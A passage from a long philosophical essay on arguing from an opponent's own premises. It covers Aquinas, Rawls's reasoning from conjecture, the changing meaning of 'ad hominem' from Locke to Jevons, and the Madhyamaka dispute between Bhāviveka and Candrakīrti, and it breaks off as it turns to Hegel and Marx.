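In December 1270, the year of the treatise, Stephen Tempier, the Bishop of Paris, condemned a list of propositions that included the single intellect. He issued a much longer list in 1277. These condemnations restricted what the university could teach, which in Chesterton's terms belongs with the sword rather than with argument. They don't show that anyone found Aquinas's argument against the single intellect convincing.

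Chesterton also mentions a report that the bishop condemned some of Aquinas's own propositions after his death. An admirer of Aquinas who counted the first list in favour of his reasoning would therefore have to count the second against it.

How his opponents responded is a better test of Aquinas's argument. Historians usually read Siger's later writings as a retreat from the single intellect, which may be the best evidence that the argument worked on the person it was meant for. But Siger wrote them after the bishop had acted, so we cannot tell how much of the change was due to Aquinas rather than prudence. Aquinas's early biographer, William of Tocco, wrote that Aquinas had pulled out the error "by the roots", using Aristotle's own words, so that nobody who could grasp those words would doubt that it was contrary to reason (the passage appears in the introduction to an English edition of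 Aquinas's treatise). But Tocco was hardly neutral, and a Church council still found it necessary to condemn the doctrine in 1513.

### Which premises for which opponent

Aquinas states part of his general rule for choosing premises near the beginning of the *Summa contra Gentiles* (I.2). A Christian can argue from the Old Testament with Jews and from the New Testament with heretical Christians. Muslims and pagans accept neither as an authority, so with them a Christian has to rely on natural reason, which everybody must assent to. Aquinas warns that natural reason is limited in questions about God.

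In the *Summa Theologiae* (I.1.8), Aquinas says that what a theologian can prove depends on what the opponent concedes. If the opponent accepts part of revelation, the theologian can appeal to an article of faith in that part to defend another. If the opponent accepts none of it, the theologian can't prove the articles of faith to him but can still answer his objections. Aquinas is confident that this is always possible, because he thinks that faith rests on truth and that nobody can prove the contrary of a truth. An unbeliever has no reason to share that confidence, but he can judge each answer on its merits.

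Aquinas's rule resembles Chesterton's maxim, but it limits him to premises that he and his opponent both accept. He thinks that the Old Testament, the New Testament and natural reason are all sources of truth, and for each opponent he picks the ones that the opponent also accepts. He therefore does not propose to argue with Muslims from the Qur'an.

Most of *De unitate intellectus* depends on premises that both sides accept, a possibility that Chesterton's choice between "his grounds" and "ours" leaves out. Aquinas could have used premises that only the Averroists held to show that they were inconsistent. Because he also believes the shared premises, he can offer the conclusion as true and recommend it to readers who have never heard of Averroes, though whether it is true still depends on those premises.

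Common ground can be very small, and Aquinas accepts that with some opponents it will not support the conclusions he cares about most. A proof directed at a particular person, which he elsewhere calls a "demonstratio ad hominem", needs only that person's agreement to its premises. An arguer who is willing to use premises he does not believe can therefore continue even when the two sides share almost nothing.

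Chesterton also dismisses external criticism too quickly, since an opponent may come to accept its principles if someone argues for them.

### Is it honest to argue from premises one rejects?

In politics, the American philosopher John Rawls also called for arguing from common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes public reason as the requirement that the rules of common life be in some sense acceptable to everyone over whom they claim authority. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) says that when citizens justify their position on fundamental political questions, they should start from premises that they accept themselves and think others could reasonably accept.

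Some people, however, believe that their religion forbids them to support equal freedom for other religions. Rawls suggests approaching them through "reasoning from conjecture". The speaker starts from what she believes to be their doctrine and tries to show them that, despite what they may think, they can accept a democratic constitution without giving up that doctrine. She might suggest to a believer that God has made tolerance a limit on human liberty. She offers this as something he could assert, but she does not assert it herself and may not believe in God.

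Rawls's conjecture is meant to prove something different from the arguments of Socrates and the resident. Socrates tells Polus that he cannot keep all his opinions, while the person who reasons from conjecture tells the believer that he can keep his faith and accept the constitution too. One consistent reading of the believer's doctrine is enough to show this, but it may not be enough for him, since he will want to know whether the reading is correct. Rawls says that Abdullahi Ahmed An-Na'im, a Muslim legal scholar who argues for a liberal interpretation of Islamic law, must present his interpretation as the right one if Muslims are to accept it.

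Rawls insists that conjecture be sincere and not manipulative. The speaker must explain her intentions openly and say that she does not assert the premises she argues from. Her purpose should be to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be partly her own.

The political theorist Andrew March has made the most sustained attempt of this kind. In *Islam and Liberal Citizenship* (2009), he asks whether Muslims can have Islamic reasons for being loyal citizens of a liberal democracy where most people are not Muslims. He starts partly from the classical jurists' teaching that a Muslim who enters a non-Muslim country under a guarantee of safety must not betray his hosts. The jurists were thinking of travellers and merchants, so March has to argue that the principle extends to citizens. Clayton and Stevens describe him as trying to construct an interpretation of Islam on which Muslims could support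 liberal values and institutions.

Clayton and Stevens, two political philosophers, doubt that outsiders are the right people to do this. They are responding to another philosopher, Wong, who used the example of Bernie Sanders to defend conjecture. In 2015 the American senator spoke at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. He presented himself as a secular Jew and quoted the New Testament to argue that Christians should regard income inequality as one of the great moral issues of the time. Wong thinks that such a speaker is sincere if she discloses her beliefs and intentions and is open to changing her mind, even about liberalism.

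Clayton and Stevens accept that such a speaker is sincere, but object that her audience may doubt it. Believers may suspect that she decided what their scripture means before she read it. They may find it arrogant of her to explain to them a faith they have lived by all their lives. If she tells them she thinks their beliefs are false, she can make matters worse, because she then seems to be humouring them for a political result. They may also think she does not know enough about their faith. Clayton and Stevens would rather leave this to fellow believers, with liberal Christians arguing with illiberal Christians and liberal Muslims with illiberal Muslims.

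They say that which approach persuades more people is an empirical question, and they offer plausible considerations but no measurements. Their proposal also returns to common ground. Like Aquinas, a Christian who argues with another Christian from the Gospels uses premises that both accept, so the question of whether he may use premises he rejects does not come up.

Schwartzman's *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012) defends Rawls's idea against the charges of insincerity and cultural imperialism, and against the complaint that outsiders lack the authority to interpret a religion. According to Clayton and Stevens, he answers the last complaint by saying that outsiders can show their scholarly credentials. Some believers will say that nobody can understand the Qur'an without reading it in Arabic, or without living as a Muslim. An outsider can learn Arabic but cannot meet the second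 demand. Clayton and Stevens, citing Schwartzman, suggest replying that a view nobody can explain to outsiders is hardly a suitable basis for exercising power over them.

The charge of insincerity seems the weakest of these, at least when the speaker does what Rawls asks. Someone who says "I don't believe this, but you do, and here is what follows from it" is asserting only that the conclusion follows, which she can sincerely believe. The resident is honest when she tells the councillor that his own rule forbids the grant, but she would be dishonest if she declared that private clubs should never get public money while hoping for a grant to the bowls club.

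Disclosure is not enough, because a speaker can announce that she is an atheist and then quote a verse in a sense she knows it does not have. She must also think that her reading of the other person's doctrine is fair and that the conclusion follows from it. Wong's second condition, being open to changing one's mind, is good but asks for more than honesty, since a person with fixed opinions can still report truthfully what someone else's opinions imply.

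Even an honest and well-informed outsider may choose the wrong premise. Clayton and Stevens observe that many believers accept what a religious authority teaches because of who teaches it, as Catholics do with the Pope. A clever reading of scripture will do little to persuade such a believer if the authority reads it differently. He reasons from the premise that the authority is right, so an outsider who wants to argue from his premises has to find out what the authority has taught.

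## Whately's sportsman and the difference from personal attack

An outsider who argues from a believer's premises can look up what the religious authority has taught. But many people never state their premises, so a critic has to infer them from how they live. In *Elements of Logic*, a textbook first published in 1826, Richard Whately describes a sportsman whose critics call him barbarous for killing harmless hares and trout for fun. The sportsman answers by asking why they eat meat.

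Whately, an English logician who later became Archbishop of Dublin, thought this a fair reply to most such critics. It shifts the burden of proof to them, so they have to explain why the sportsman's killing is wrong and their eating meat is not. He noticed that they usually explained it badly. When they said that people need meat, he pointed out that much of humanity lived in good health without it. When they said that animals would overrun the earth if nobody ate them, he replied that this would not justify eating fish, and that it would justify Jonathan Swift's satirical proposal to reduce the population of Ireland by eating its babies. He thought the critics ate meat because they liked the taste and were reluctant to admit it.

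If he is right, the critics believe that killing animals for pleasure is wrong, that they have animals killed for their pleasure, and that they are doing nothing wrong. These beliefs are inconsistent, at least if paying a butcher is no better than pulling the trigger. But the critics can choose which one to give up, as the councillor could. One might decide that hunting is acceptable after all, while another might become a vegetarian and repeat the accusation, and the sportsman would have no answer for her. He has shown that meat-eaters owe him an explanation, but not that hunting is permissible.

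Hitchcock reports that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, in *Formal Logic* (1847), objected that the two cases are not parallel, because the sportsman enjoys the killing while the diner enjoys only the meal. For a true parallel, De Morgan thought, the critic would have to have become a butcher for amusement.

Whether this difference matters depends on the critics' objection. If they objected to killing animals unnecessarily, the diner is as guilty as the sportsman, and what each of them enjoys is irrelevant. De Morgan is right if they meant that taking pleasure in killing is barbarous, and they can then go on eating meat. In either case, De Morgan has offered the kind of explanation the sportsman asked for, so his objection doesn't show that the sportsman was wrong to ask.

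### How "ad hominem" changed its meaning

Whately calls the sportsman's reply an "argumentum ad hominem". The idea goes back to Aristotle, who distinguished absolute proof from proof "relative to this person". Aristotle's questioner had to get every premise from his opponent's answers. Woods (2007) points out in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem* that this stops the questioner from assuming the point in dispute, but he may have to ask a great many questions.

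By the seventeenth century, logic textbooks used "ad hominem" for any argument from an opponent's concessions. Galileo used the term for arguments whose premises his opponents accepted and he did not. In *The Concept of Ad Hominem Argument in Galileo and Locke*, Finocchiaro (2005) writes that Galileo argued this way very often, and that his discussions of it suggest Locke took some ideas from him.

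John Locke gave the standard definition of arguing ad hominem in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690): "to press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". He warned that another man is not in the right just "because he has shown me that I am in the wrong", since they may both be wrong. This warning has less force when only two answers are possible, as in many AI debates, because refuting one favours the other. Leibniz, who wrote a long reply to the *Essay*, thought the method deserved more credit, since it shows that one of the opponent's assertions is false and that he is mistaken whichever one it is.

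Scholars disagree about whether Locke meant to condemn such arguments. ICAR's *Ad hominem*, an encyclopedia entry from a French research laboratory, says that he rejected them as fallacious. The logician Charles Hamblin thought that Locke had not clearly condemned any of the types of argument he listed. Longaker (2014), in *John Locke’s Practice of Argumentation*, looks instead at how Locke argued in his own controversies. One of his opponents, John Edwards, argued that Locke's book on Christianity led to denying the Trinity, and then classed him with known heretics. Locke treated arguments from his own premises as legitimate, though mistaken, and answered them. He objected only when Edwards tried to shame him by association. Locke also drew unwelcome conclusions from his opponents' premises, so he probably did not think the method improper.

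Aristotle said that a person can answer a bad argument either by finding its flaw or by a solution "relative to the man". Medieval logicians used the Latin version of this phrase, "solutio ad hominem", for a sham answer that attacks the questioner instead of his argument. By Whately's time, this idea had begun to merge with the argumentum ad hominem. He complained that other writers on logic loosely described it as an argument addressed to a person's circumstances, character, opinions or past conduct. De Morgan defined it even more loosely, as any argument with some reference to the person addressed, and he thought that such arguments generally answered the wrong point.

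The textbook writer W. S. Jevons completed the change from Locke's meaning of ad hominem. In 1882 he defined it as an argument that rests on the character or position of the people involved rather than the merits of the case, and classed it as a fallacy. His best example is the note a solicitor passes to a barrister: "No case; abuse the plaintiff's attorney".

Not everyone outside the universities had heard about the change. In *Scientific versus Bucolic Vivisection*, an 1885 letter to The Spectator, James Cotter Morison calls the argumentum ad hominem "a fair weapon in controversy" and claims that all writers on logic agree. He was answering E. A. Freeman, who had called it fallacious. They were quarrelling about people who wanted to ban experiments on live animals but did not mind spurring a horse. Morison imagines a league of gin drinkers who get Parliament to outlaw claret. Everything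 they say against claret may be true, he writes, but they must either put down all strong drink or leave the claret drinkers alone. The magazine's editor added a note denying the parallel, arguing that cruelty to working animals was falling into discredit, while vivisection was a new profession that needed more victims every year.

Morison's example is better than the sportsman's because it concerns a law. A gin drinker may be right that claret is harmful, but a law against claret alone needs a reason for treating the two drinks differently. Even so, Morison's argument doesn't establish whether Parliament should ban both drinks or neither.

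### The mistake Whately identified

Whately did think that ad hominem arguments could be used fallaciously. Such an argument, he said, establishes that "this man is bound to admit it", not that "such and such is the fact", and he considered it entirely fair if the arguer is open about this. His example is Jesus, who defended healing on the Sabbath by reminding his critics that they would pull an animal out of a pit on that day. Some Jews of the period would not have done so, since the Damascus Document, one of the texts from the community that left the Dead Sea Scrolls, forbids it. A member of that community could have heard the exchange and still believed that healing on the Sabbath was wrong.

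In Whately's view, the argument becomes a fallacy when the arguer celebrates as if he had proved his conclusion absolutely. If the sportsman tells his wife he has proved there is nothing wrong with shooting hares, he has replaced a conclusion about his critics with one about hares. Parry and Hacker named this mistake "illicit metabasis", from a Greek word for passing from one thing to another. Whately says it is a fallacy only if the arguer deceives or tries to deceive, which seems wrong, because a sportsman who sincerely believes he has settled the matter has reasoned just as badly as one who is bluffing.

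Hitchcock thinks it is confusing to call this an ad hominem fallacy, because the argument from commitments was sound and the speaker only exaggerated what it had proved. He also doubts that the mistake is common or convincing enough to count as a fallacy, and most modern textbooks leave it out. But Socrates seems to make it in his argument with Polus, and readers have debated that proof ever since.

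### Four ways of answering a critic

The term "ad hominem" now covers at least four kinds of argument. One is the argument from stated commitments, in which the arguer uses what the other person has said. ICAR gives the example of a former president who wants to shorten the presidential term from five years to four. An opponent points out that, while in office, he said the country's institutions needed five. He can reply that times have changed, that his opponent has misquoted him, or that he is happy to be inconsistent. Only the first two replies address the argument, because in the third he refuses to be held to anything he says.

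An argument from conduct, usually called "tu quoque" (Latin for "you too"), uses what the person has done. The sportsman's reply is an example. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, another version of Hitchcock's paper, discusses Canadian ministers who urged Canadians to spend their winter holidays in Canada but took their own in Florida and the Caribbean. The ministers may have been right about where Canadians should holiday, but their conduct raised the question of why the advice did not apply to them.

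An attack on credibility gives listeners a reason not to take someone's word. Woods imagines Sarah and Harry disagreeing about whether their acquaintance Lou had dinner with another woman. Sarah says Lou would never do that, and Harry says he saw them. If Sarah knows that Harry is a liar, she has good reason not to believe him. But she can't conclude Lou stayed home, since liars sometimes tell the truth. Harry's character would also matter much less if he had a photograph.

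Personal abuse gives listeners nothing that helps them judge the claim in dispute. In 1970 Hees, a Canadian member of parliament, told Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau that a government plane could fly to Biafra if it made the proper stops. Hees knew this because he had bought the plane. Trudeau answered that the plane would not need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. He was mocking Hees's reputation for drinking and did not address the plane's range.

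In practice, speakers often combine these. Longaker notes Walton's point that a charge of inconsistency can turn into a personal attack when the critic adds that only a dishonest person would contradict himself like that. This claim about character needs its own evidence, since the former president may have changed his mind for good reasons.

### Are any of these fallacies?

Popular logic textbooks, such as those by Hurley and by Copi and Cohen, treat arguments from conduct, allegations of bias and abuse all as fallacies, because a person's conduct and character have no bearing on whether his claims are true or his arguments good. The philosophers Johnson and Blair are more careful in their textbook. They count a personal attack as a fallacy only if it can be shown to be irrelevant, and they accept that it can be relevant when someone asks to be believed as an expert or a witness, or is standing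 for public office.

Hitchcock replies that logicians traditionally understand a fallacy as a fairly common mistake in reasoning that tends to deceive people. An argument from commitments involves no such mistake. Someone who points out an inconsistency between words and conduct is usually asking for an explanation, which is reasonable. Trudeau's joke contained no reasoning, so it wasn't a fallacy either. As for credibility, Hitchcock discusses a fur industry official who responded to Brigitte Bardot's campaign against the Canadian seal hunt by listing her French convictions for inciting hatred. The press had reported no arguments from Bardot, only an appeal that attracted attention because she was famous, so he thinks it was relevant to ask whether she deserved to be heard as a champion of compassion.

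Woods agrees with Hitchcock and adds that a person's conduct can raise doubts about his case. If Harry smokes while telling Sarah that nobody should, she may wonder whether he means only that people should not smoke heavily, whether his reasons can be any good if he doesn't act on them, or whether he believes them. These are sensible questions, but smoking is a poor example because an addict can find the reasons against smoking excellent and still smoke.

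Hitchcock's claim that real people seldom make the textbook mistake is harder to accept, because he supports it with a few examples that he reads generously. One is a slide from a talk on climate change, which said that almost all critics of climate predictions were backed by people with much to lose. When someone asked the speaker, a government cloud physicist named Howard Barker, what the audience should conclude, he answered that the critics were not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth. He later agreed that his point had been to warn the audience to examine the critics' arguments closely, but only after Hitchcock suggested by e-mail that such remarks are usually meant that way. Some of the audience had probably drawn a stronger conclusion by then.

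Hitchcock also quotes Adam Smith, who told his students that the philosopher Lord Shaftesbury was too weak and sickly for abstract reasoning. Smith was drawing a conclusion about the quality of a man's work from his constitution. Hitchcock considers the inference very doubtful but says nobody can dismiss it merely because it concerns the person.

The textbooks are surely right that a speaker's faults don't make his claims false. *Is there a Case for Ad Hominem Arguments?* (1984), a reply to a philosopher who had defended such arguments in certain situations, sets out the form people usually have in mind, which says that a proposal's advocates have bad traits. Nothing about the proposal follows from that. But few speakers put the argument so plainly, and they may not need to. Whately remarks that a speaker who can't prove his point but makes the audience laugh at something else has, in practice,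 achieved the same result. A member of parliament who laughed at Trudeau's joke may have concluded that the plane couldn't reach Biafra. That would be a mistake whether or not Trudeau committed a fallacy, and the textbooks are useful for warning listeners against it.

### Johnstone's thesis

In a 1952 article and in his book *Philosophy and Argument* (1959), the American philosopher Henry Johnstone held that every valid philosophical argument is ad hominem in the older sense. Textbooks at the time were warning students against ad hominem arguments.

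His reason was that a philosophical position partly determines what its holder will accept as evidence. Suppose a woman who believes in souls is arguing with a materialist, who thinks that everything is physical. If she appeals to her direct awareness of her own soul, he will deny that she has it. If he appeals to brain science, she will say that it describes only the body. Each of them assumes what the other disputes. She will do better to start from something he says himself, perhaps that he believes in materialism because the evidence supports it. She can then argue that in a purely physical world nobody could believe anything for a reason. He may have a good answer, but he can't dismiss the objection as irrelevant to his position.

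Johnstone uses "valid" in an unusual way, to mean something like "has force against the position it attacks". Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, regardless of who accepts them. In Johnstone's sense, a criticism from outside a position might be entirely correct and still not count as valid, because the holder of the position refuses to listen to it.

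He also seems to underestimate how much philosophers agree on. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases in which someone has a justified true belief but, most readers feel, does not have knowledge. Many philosophers who had defined knowledge as justified true belief agreed and gave up the definition. Johnstone could call Gettier's argument ad hominem because it relied on a judgement that Gettier's opponents accepted. But Gettier made that judgement himself, and so did readers who had never held the definition. If arguments from common ground count as ad hominem, Johnstone's thesis amounts to little more than the claim that people aren't persuaded by premises they reject. Otherwise, Gettier's argument is a counterexample, and so is Aquinas's argument that "this man understands".

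Johnstone's thesis is philosophical, so by its own standard any valid argument for it has force only against people who already accept that argument's premises. The thesis could still be true, but everyone else may ignore it. If it were true, Locke's warning would apply to all of philosophy. Philosophers could show that their opponents were inconsistent, but they could not establish their own views by doing so. Some philosophers have been content with that, because they claimed to have no view to establish.

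## Bhāviveka and Candrakīrti on refuting without a thesis

Nāgārjuna, an Indian Buddhist of about the second century, wrote that he had no thesis for his critics to fault. He founded Madhyamaka, the "middle way" school, whose followers, the Mādhyamikas, hold that all things are empty, meaning that nothing has a nature of its own, independent of the conditions that produce it. The Mādhyamikas argued mostly by showing that other people's views had absurd consequences. In the sixth century they began to disagree about whether that was enough.

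Bhāviveka and Candrakīrti disagreed about a short argument by Buddhapālita. Nāgārjuna's main work opens with the claim that nothing arises from itself, from something else, from both, or without a cause. In a commentary on it written around 500, Buddhapālita defended the first part of this claim against the Sāṅkhyas, a non-Buddhist school who thought that an effect already exists in its cause. In their view, a pot exists in the clay before the potter starts work, and he only makes it manifest. Buddhapālita replied that things do not arise from themselves, because their arising would be pointless and would never stop. Something that already exists has no need to arise. If it arose anyway, its existence would not prevent it from arising again, and it would go on arising forever.

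Indian logicians call this kind of argument a *prasaṅga*, or consequence. Buddhapālita argues that arising would be pointless if the Sāṅkhyas were right. Neither he nor they think that it is pointless, and he leaves them to decide what to give up.

### Bhāviveka's objections

Bhāviveka, another commentator on Nāgārjuna, wrote a few decades later and thought this was a poor way to argue. *In Clear Words* (MacDonald, 2015) translates his criticisms. He complained that Buddhapālita had given no reason or example and had not dealt with the Sāṅkhyas' likely replies, and that his argument implied something no Mādhyamika could accept.

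Buddhapālita gave two reasons, but Bhāviveka counted neither as a reason because he followed the strict rules for proofs set out by Dignāga, a Buddhist logician of the early sixth century. A typical proof is "There is fire on the mountain because there is smoke on it, as in a kitchen." The reason has to be true of the mountain, and both parties to the debate have to accept that it is. "Because arising would be pointless" fails this test because neither party thinks that arising is pointless.

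Bhāviveka argued that the sense faculties do not ultimately arise from themselves, because they already exist, like consciousness. This is an independent (*svatantra*) inference, meaning that the arguer puts forward the thesis and its premises as his own. Bhāviveka looked for common ground, as Aquinas did with the Averroists, and chose consciousness as his example because both sides could accept it. The Sāṅkhyas thought it was eternal and never arose, and Mādhyamikas accept that it exists in the everyday sense.

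The Sāṅkhyas would probably have asked what "from itself" means. If a Mādhyamika means that a finished pot does not produce itself again, they agree, and he has proved nothing against them. If he means that a pot that already exists as clay does not arise, they disagree, because they hold that everything that arises does so in this way.

The last objection concerns what Buddhapālita has to believe. Let S stand for "things arise from themselves" and P for "their arising is pointless". His argument says

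if S, then P.

To conclude that S is false, he also needs "not P", the claim that arising has a point. Bhāviveka took him to be committed to this claim. If arising has a point, things do arise, and if they do not arise from themselves, they presumably arise from something else, which Nāgārjuna had denied in the same verse.

### Denying something without affirming anything

Whether this objection succeeds depends partly on what a denial implies. Someone who says that fat Devadatta does not eat during the day in effect affirms that he eats at night. Other denials affirm nothing else. For example, someone who says that ghosts do not come in through the window may mean either that they use the door or that there are no ghosts.

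Nāgārjuna's four denials are consistent if he meant them in this second way. A person who does not believe in ghosts can deny that they come in through the window, through the door, through both or through neither. In the same way, if nothing arises, nothing arises from itself, from something else, from both or without a cause. MacDonald thinks Bhāviveka was the first to bring the distinction between the two kinds of denial into Madhyamaka. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Madhyamaka*, he criticised Buddhapālita for failing to make clear which kind Nāgārjuna intended.

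The distinction saves Nāgārjuna from contradicting himself, but he still has a view. Someone who denies that ghosts exist has a view about ghosts, and is wrong if even one exists. In the same way, "Nothing arises" is a claim, and it is false if pots arise.

### Whose premise is it?

Candrakīrti, who wrote in the early seventh century, defended Buddhapālita in a long commentary. On his account, the premise that arising has a point belongs to the Sāṅkhyas, who think that things really arise and so have to accept whatever follows from it. Words, he says, do not take away a speaker's independence as men "armed with sticks and rope" do, and Buddhapālita intended only to deny his opponents' thesis. A Sāṅkhya who gives up arising from itself, but still wants real things to arise, will have to say that they arise from something else, and Candrakīrti has objections to that view too.

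Candrakīrti also sees no need for a formal reason and example. He thinks a sensible opponent will give up his view once he sees that it conflicts with something else he maintains. Candrakīrti says "we do not debate with a madman" of an opponent too shameless to do so, since a formal proof would not move him either.

This is too quick, because the Sāṅkhyas had a reasonable answer. MacDonald reports that in Bhāviveka's commentary they complain that "arising from itself" misrepresents their view. They believe the pot exists in the clay in an unmanifest form, and the potter makes it manifest. His work has a point, because nobody can carry water in a lump of clay, and it ends when the pot is finished. Candrakīrti replies that manifestation is arising under another name, because in both cases we perceive the pot only afterwards. MacDonald admits that the Mādhyamikas ignored the complexities of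 the Sāṅkhya theory in order to refute it. A better reply would ask whether the manifestation was already in the clay. If it was, the potter had nothing to do, and if it was not, something new has come into being.

For anyone who insists on a formal proof, Candrakīrti finds one in Buddhapālita's words. A pot standing in front of us does not need to arise again, because it already exists. The Sāṅkhyas think the pot in the clay already exists too, so by their own account it does not need to arise either. This proof has a reason and an example, but only the Sāṅkhyas have to accept them.

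The two commentators therefore disagree about who has to accept the premises of a proof. Bhāviveka follows Dignāga's rule that both parties must, while Candrakīrti thinks the opponent's acceptance is enough to refute him. Candrakīrti compares debates to lawsuits, in which the verdict sometimes depends on a witness both parties trust and sometimes on one party's own statement. The comparison works for the two debaters, but not for a judge who wants to know whether clay contains a pot. A defendant's confession is good evidence because he was there when the crime was committed, but a Sāṅkhya has no special knowledge of clay, so his admission that it contains a pot gives the judge no reason to think that it does.

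Candrakīrti is also not always careful about what his opponents admit. In another example, the opponent thinks that the eye sees. He grants that it does not see itself and that whatever does not see itself, such as a pot, sees nothing else either. These admissions imply that the eye sees nothing. But a knife can cut bread without cutting itself, and an opponent who noticed this would reject the general rule. Candrakīrti may not even have attributed the rule to him. In the surviving manuscripts, the opponent connects not seeing oneself with *seeing* other things, and MacDonald corrects the text because the argument makes no sense otherwise.

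Candrakīrti does better when he uses Bhāviveka's own rules against him. Bhāviveka's proof was about what is ultimately the case, but he believed that ultimately there are no sense faculties, so one of the two parties, Bhāviveka himself, does not accept the proof's subject. Bhāviveka had used this kind of objection against others. When an opponent argued that inner things must have arisen because people go about and do things, Bhāviveka answered that ultimately nobody goes anywhere, so the reason was not established.

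MacDonald notes that Bhāviveka had already answered a similar complaint by saying that he accepts the sense faculties in the everyday sense. This answer helps only if premises about the everyday world can support a conclusion about ultimate reality. His proof also has less common ground than he hoped, because the Sāṅkhyas do not agree that whatever already exists does not arise. They hold that a pot already exists in the clay and still arises from it.

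A Tibetan commentary published in English by the Tsadra Foundation (2025) traces the dispute to whether anything exists on its own. On this view, people who disagree about that do not share a subject to argue about, so they can only use reasons that the other side acknowledges.

Tibetan scholars later named two schools after the dispute, Svātantrika for Bhāviveka's independent inferences and Prāsaṅgika for Candrakīrti's consequences. No Indian Mādhyamika used these names. *Resurrecting Candrakīrti* explains that prominent Tibetans of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries all spoke of a Prāsaṅgika school founded by Buddhapālita and Candrakīrti. Tibetans generally treat Candrakīrti as the authority, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Madhyamaka Buddhist Philosophy*, later commentators had more influence in India than he did.

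### "For me there is no thesis"

Candrakīrti says that a Mādhyamika should not use independent inferences because he has no position of his own to prove. In support, he quotes a verse by Nāgārjuna, who says that he would have a certain fault if he had a thesis, but "for me there is no thesis".

Nāgārjuna was answering an opponent who thought that the sentence "all things are empty" defeated itself. The opponent argued that if the sentence is a real thing with its own nature, then not everything is empty, and if it is as empty as everything else, it cannot refute anybody.

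On a literal reading, Nāgārjuna replies that he holds no views at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Candrakīrti's Mādhyamika in roughly this way, as someone who argues only until other philosophers see that their positions are inadequate and fall silent, and who need not be consistent himself. But "I have no thesis" looks very much like a thesis. Someone who really had none could keep quiet, but he could not offer that statement as a reply to a critic, as Nāgārjuna does.

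MacDonald reads Nāgārjuna more narrowly, as denying that his sentence is a real thing with a nature of its own, but not that he means something by it. She finds support in Claus Oetke, who takes Nāgārjuna to be saying that his act of assertion, like everything else, does not exist on the final level of analysis. On MacDonald's reading, Candrakīrti later turned a remark about one sentence into a rejection of all theses about what exists or does not exist.

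Read this way, Nāgārjuna's reply assumes that all things are empty, which his opponent disputes. The reply is still fair, because the opponent had accused him of contradicting himself, and anyone accused of that may use his own premises to show that they are consistent. Nāgārjuna adds in the same work that a cart is also empty but still carries wood, so an empty sentence may still be able to refute someone.

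Other scholars think a Mādhyamika rejects only certain kinds of thesis. Yotsuya, whom MacDonald quotes, takes Candrakīrti to mean that he has no position according to which something ultimately exists or does not exist. David Seyfort Ruegg similarly translates a related verse by Nāgārjuna's follower Āryadeva as being about someone who has no position that posits an entity. On these readings, "I have no thesis" is not self-defeating, because it posits no entity. But "all things are empty" is still a view in the ordinary sense, and it is fair to ask a Mādhyamika why they hold it.

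Bhāviveka was willing to answer that question. Indian debaters looked down on people who attacked other views without stating one of their own, a practice they called *vitaṇḍā*. Bhāviveka insisted that Mādhyamikas did not do this, because they held that all phenomena are empty and were prepared to defend that view. This seems a franker description of the school than Candrakīrti's. Candrakīrti himself states a view in an earlier book, where he says that wisdom consists in realising that no phenomena come into being.

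Because Bhāviveka stated a view, he faced a different problem, which Fong raises in a thesis on one of his shorter works: how can he prove emptiness by reasoning, which uses concepts and words, if emptiness is beyond both? Bhāviveka compared the Buddha's teachings to a ladder that a person climbs until he can get over a wall. Words can give a person a general idea of emptiness, even if he has to see it for himself.

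### The Greek sceptics

Some Greek philosophers had also tried to argue without a view of their own. Arcesilaus, who headed Plato's Academy in the third century BC, argued against the Stoics largely from their own doctrines. The Stoics said that a wise man never holds mere opinions, because he assents only to impressions that could not be false. Arcesilaus replied that there are no such impressions, since a false one can always look exactly like a true one, as one twin looks like another. A wise man would therefore never assent to anything, which the Stoics could not accept. Arcesilaus took the rule against opinions from the Stoics and did not have to believe it himself, but they did not share his claim about impressions, so he had to support it with examples that they would find hard to deny.

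The Pyrrhonian sceptics, known mainly through the physician Sextus Empiricus, opposed every argument with an equally strong one and suspended judgement. Sextus compared his sceptical phrases to a purgative drug, which leaves the body along with what it drives out. Like Candrakīrti, he was content to live by everyday appearances. But he said only that he could not decide whether the views he attacked were false, whereas Candrakīrti says outright that nothing arises from itself, even in the everyday sense. Sextus therefore came closer to having no thesis, but he gave up the claim to have refuted anyone.

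### Can a critic do without a view of his own?

A critic needs no view of his own if he argues with one opponent at a time and claims nothing once that opponent falls silent. Candrakīrti describes Buddhapālita as *questioning* the Sāṅkhyas about the purpose of arising, and someone who asks a question need not assert anything. The critic can even borrow the opponent's rules of reasoning, as the sceptics often did with Stoic logic.

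His position becomes unstable when he draws a general conclusion, such as that nothing arises. He then needs the four ways of arising to be the only ones, and he must have ruled out each of them on premises he accepts himself. Refutations that rest on different opponents' premises don't combine into a general refutation. Suppose the Sāṅkhyas' premises rule out things arising from themselves, and another school's premises rule out things arising from other things. Only someone who accepts both sets of premises has a reason to reject both kinds of arising, and there may be no such person.

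Buddhapālita argued against arising from something else on the grounds that if an effect were simply different from its cause, anything could come from anything. Candrakīrti added that darkness could then come from light. The Sāṅkhyas would have welcomed this argument, since it was one of their own reasons for thinking that a pot must already exist in the clay.

An onlooker might think that a barley plant is a different thing from the seed it grew from, and that barley seeds produce only barley because of what is inside them. He does not believe that the plant already exists in the seed, so the argument against the Sāṅkhyas does not apply to him. Nor does he think that being different from its cause is all an effect needs, so he can also resist the argument against arising from something else. He can still learn two things from the debate, whoever won it:

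- If an effect already exists in full, its cause has nothing left to do.
- If an effect only had to be different from its cause, anything could come from anything.

He can accept both statements and still believe that barley grows from seed, but he will have to explain how it does so without making either mistake.

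## Marx's critique of the wage contract by its own standards

Candrakīrti was satisfied when an opponent saw that his view contradicted itself and gave it up. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought that a refutation should also develop a better view out of the old one. Later writers extended this method from philosophers to whole societies. The best-known example is Karl Marx's account of what happens when a worker freely sells his capacity to work at its full price.

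### Hegel on refuting Spinoza

The seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Spinoza held that only one thing, which he called substance, exists independently, and that individual people depend on it much as waves depend on the sea. Some critics objected that a self-conscious person is free and exists in his own right. In *Science of Logic*, Hegel argued that this objection was useless as a refutation because Spinoza's system "need only refuse to recognise those assumptions". For Hegel, a genuine refutation must meet an opponent "on his own ground", which is also the point of Chesterton's maxim.

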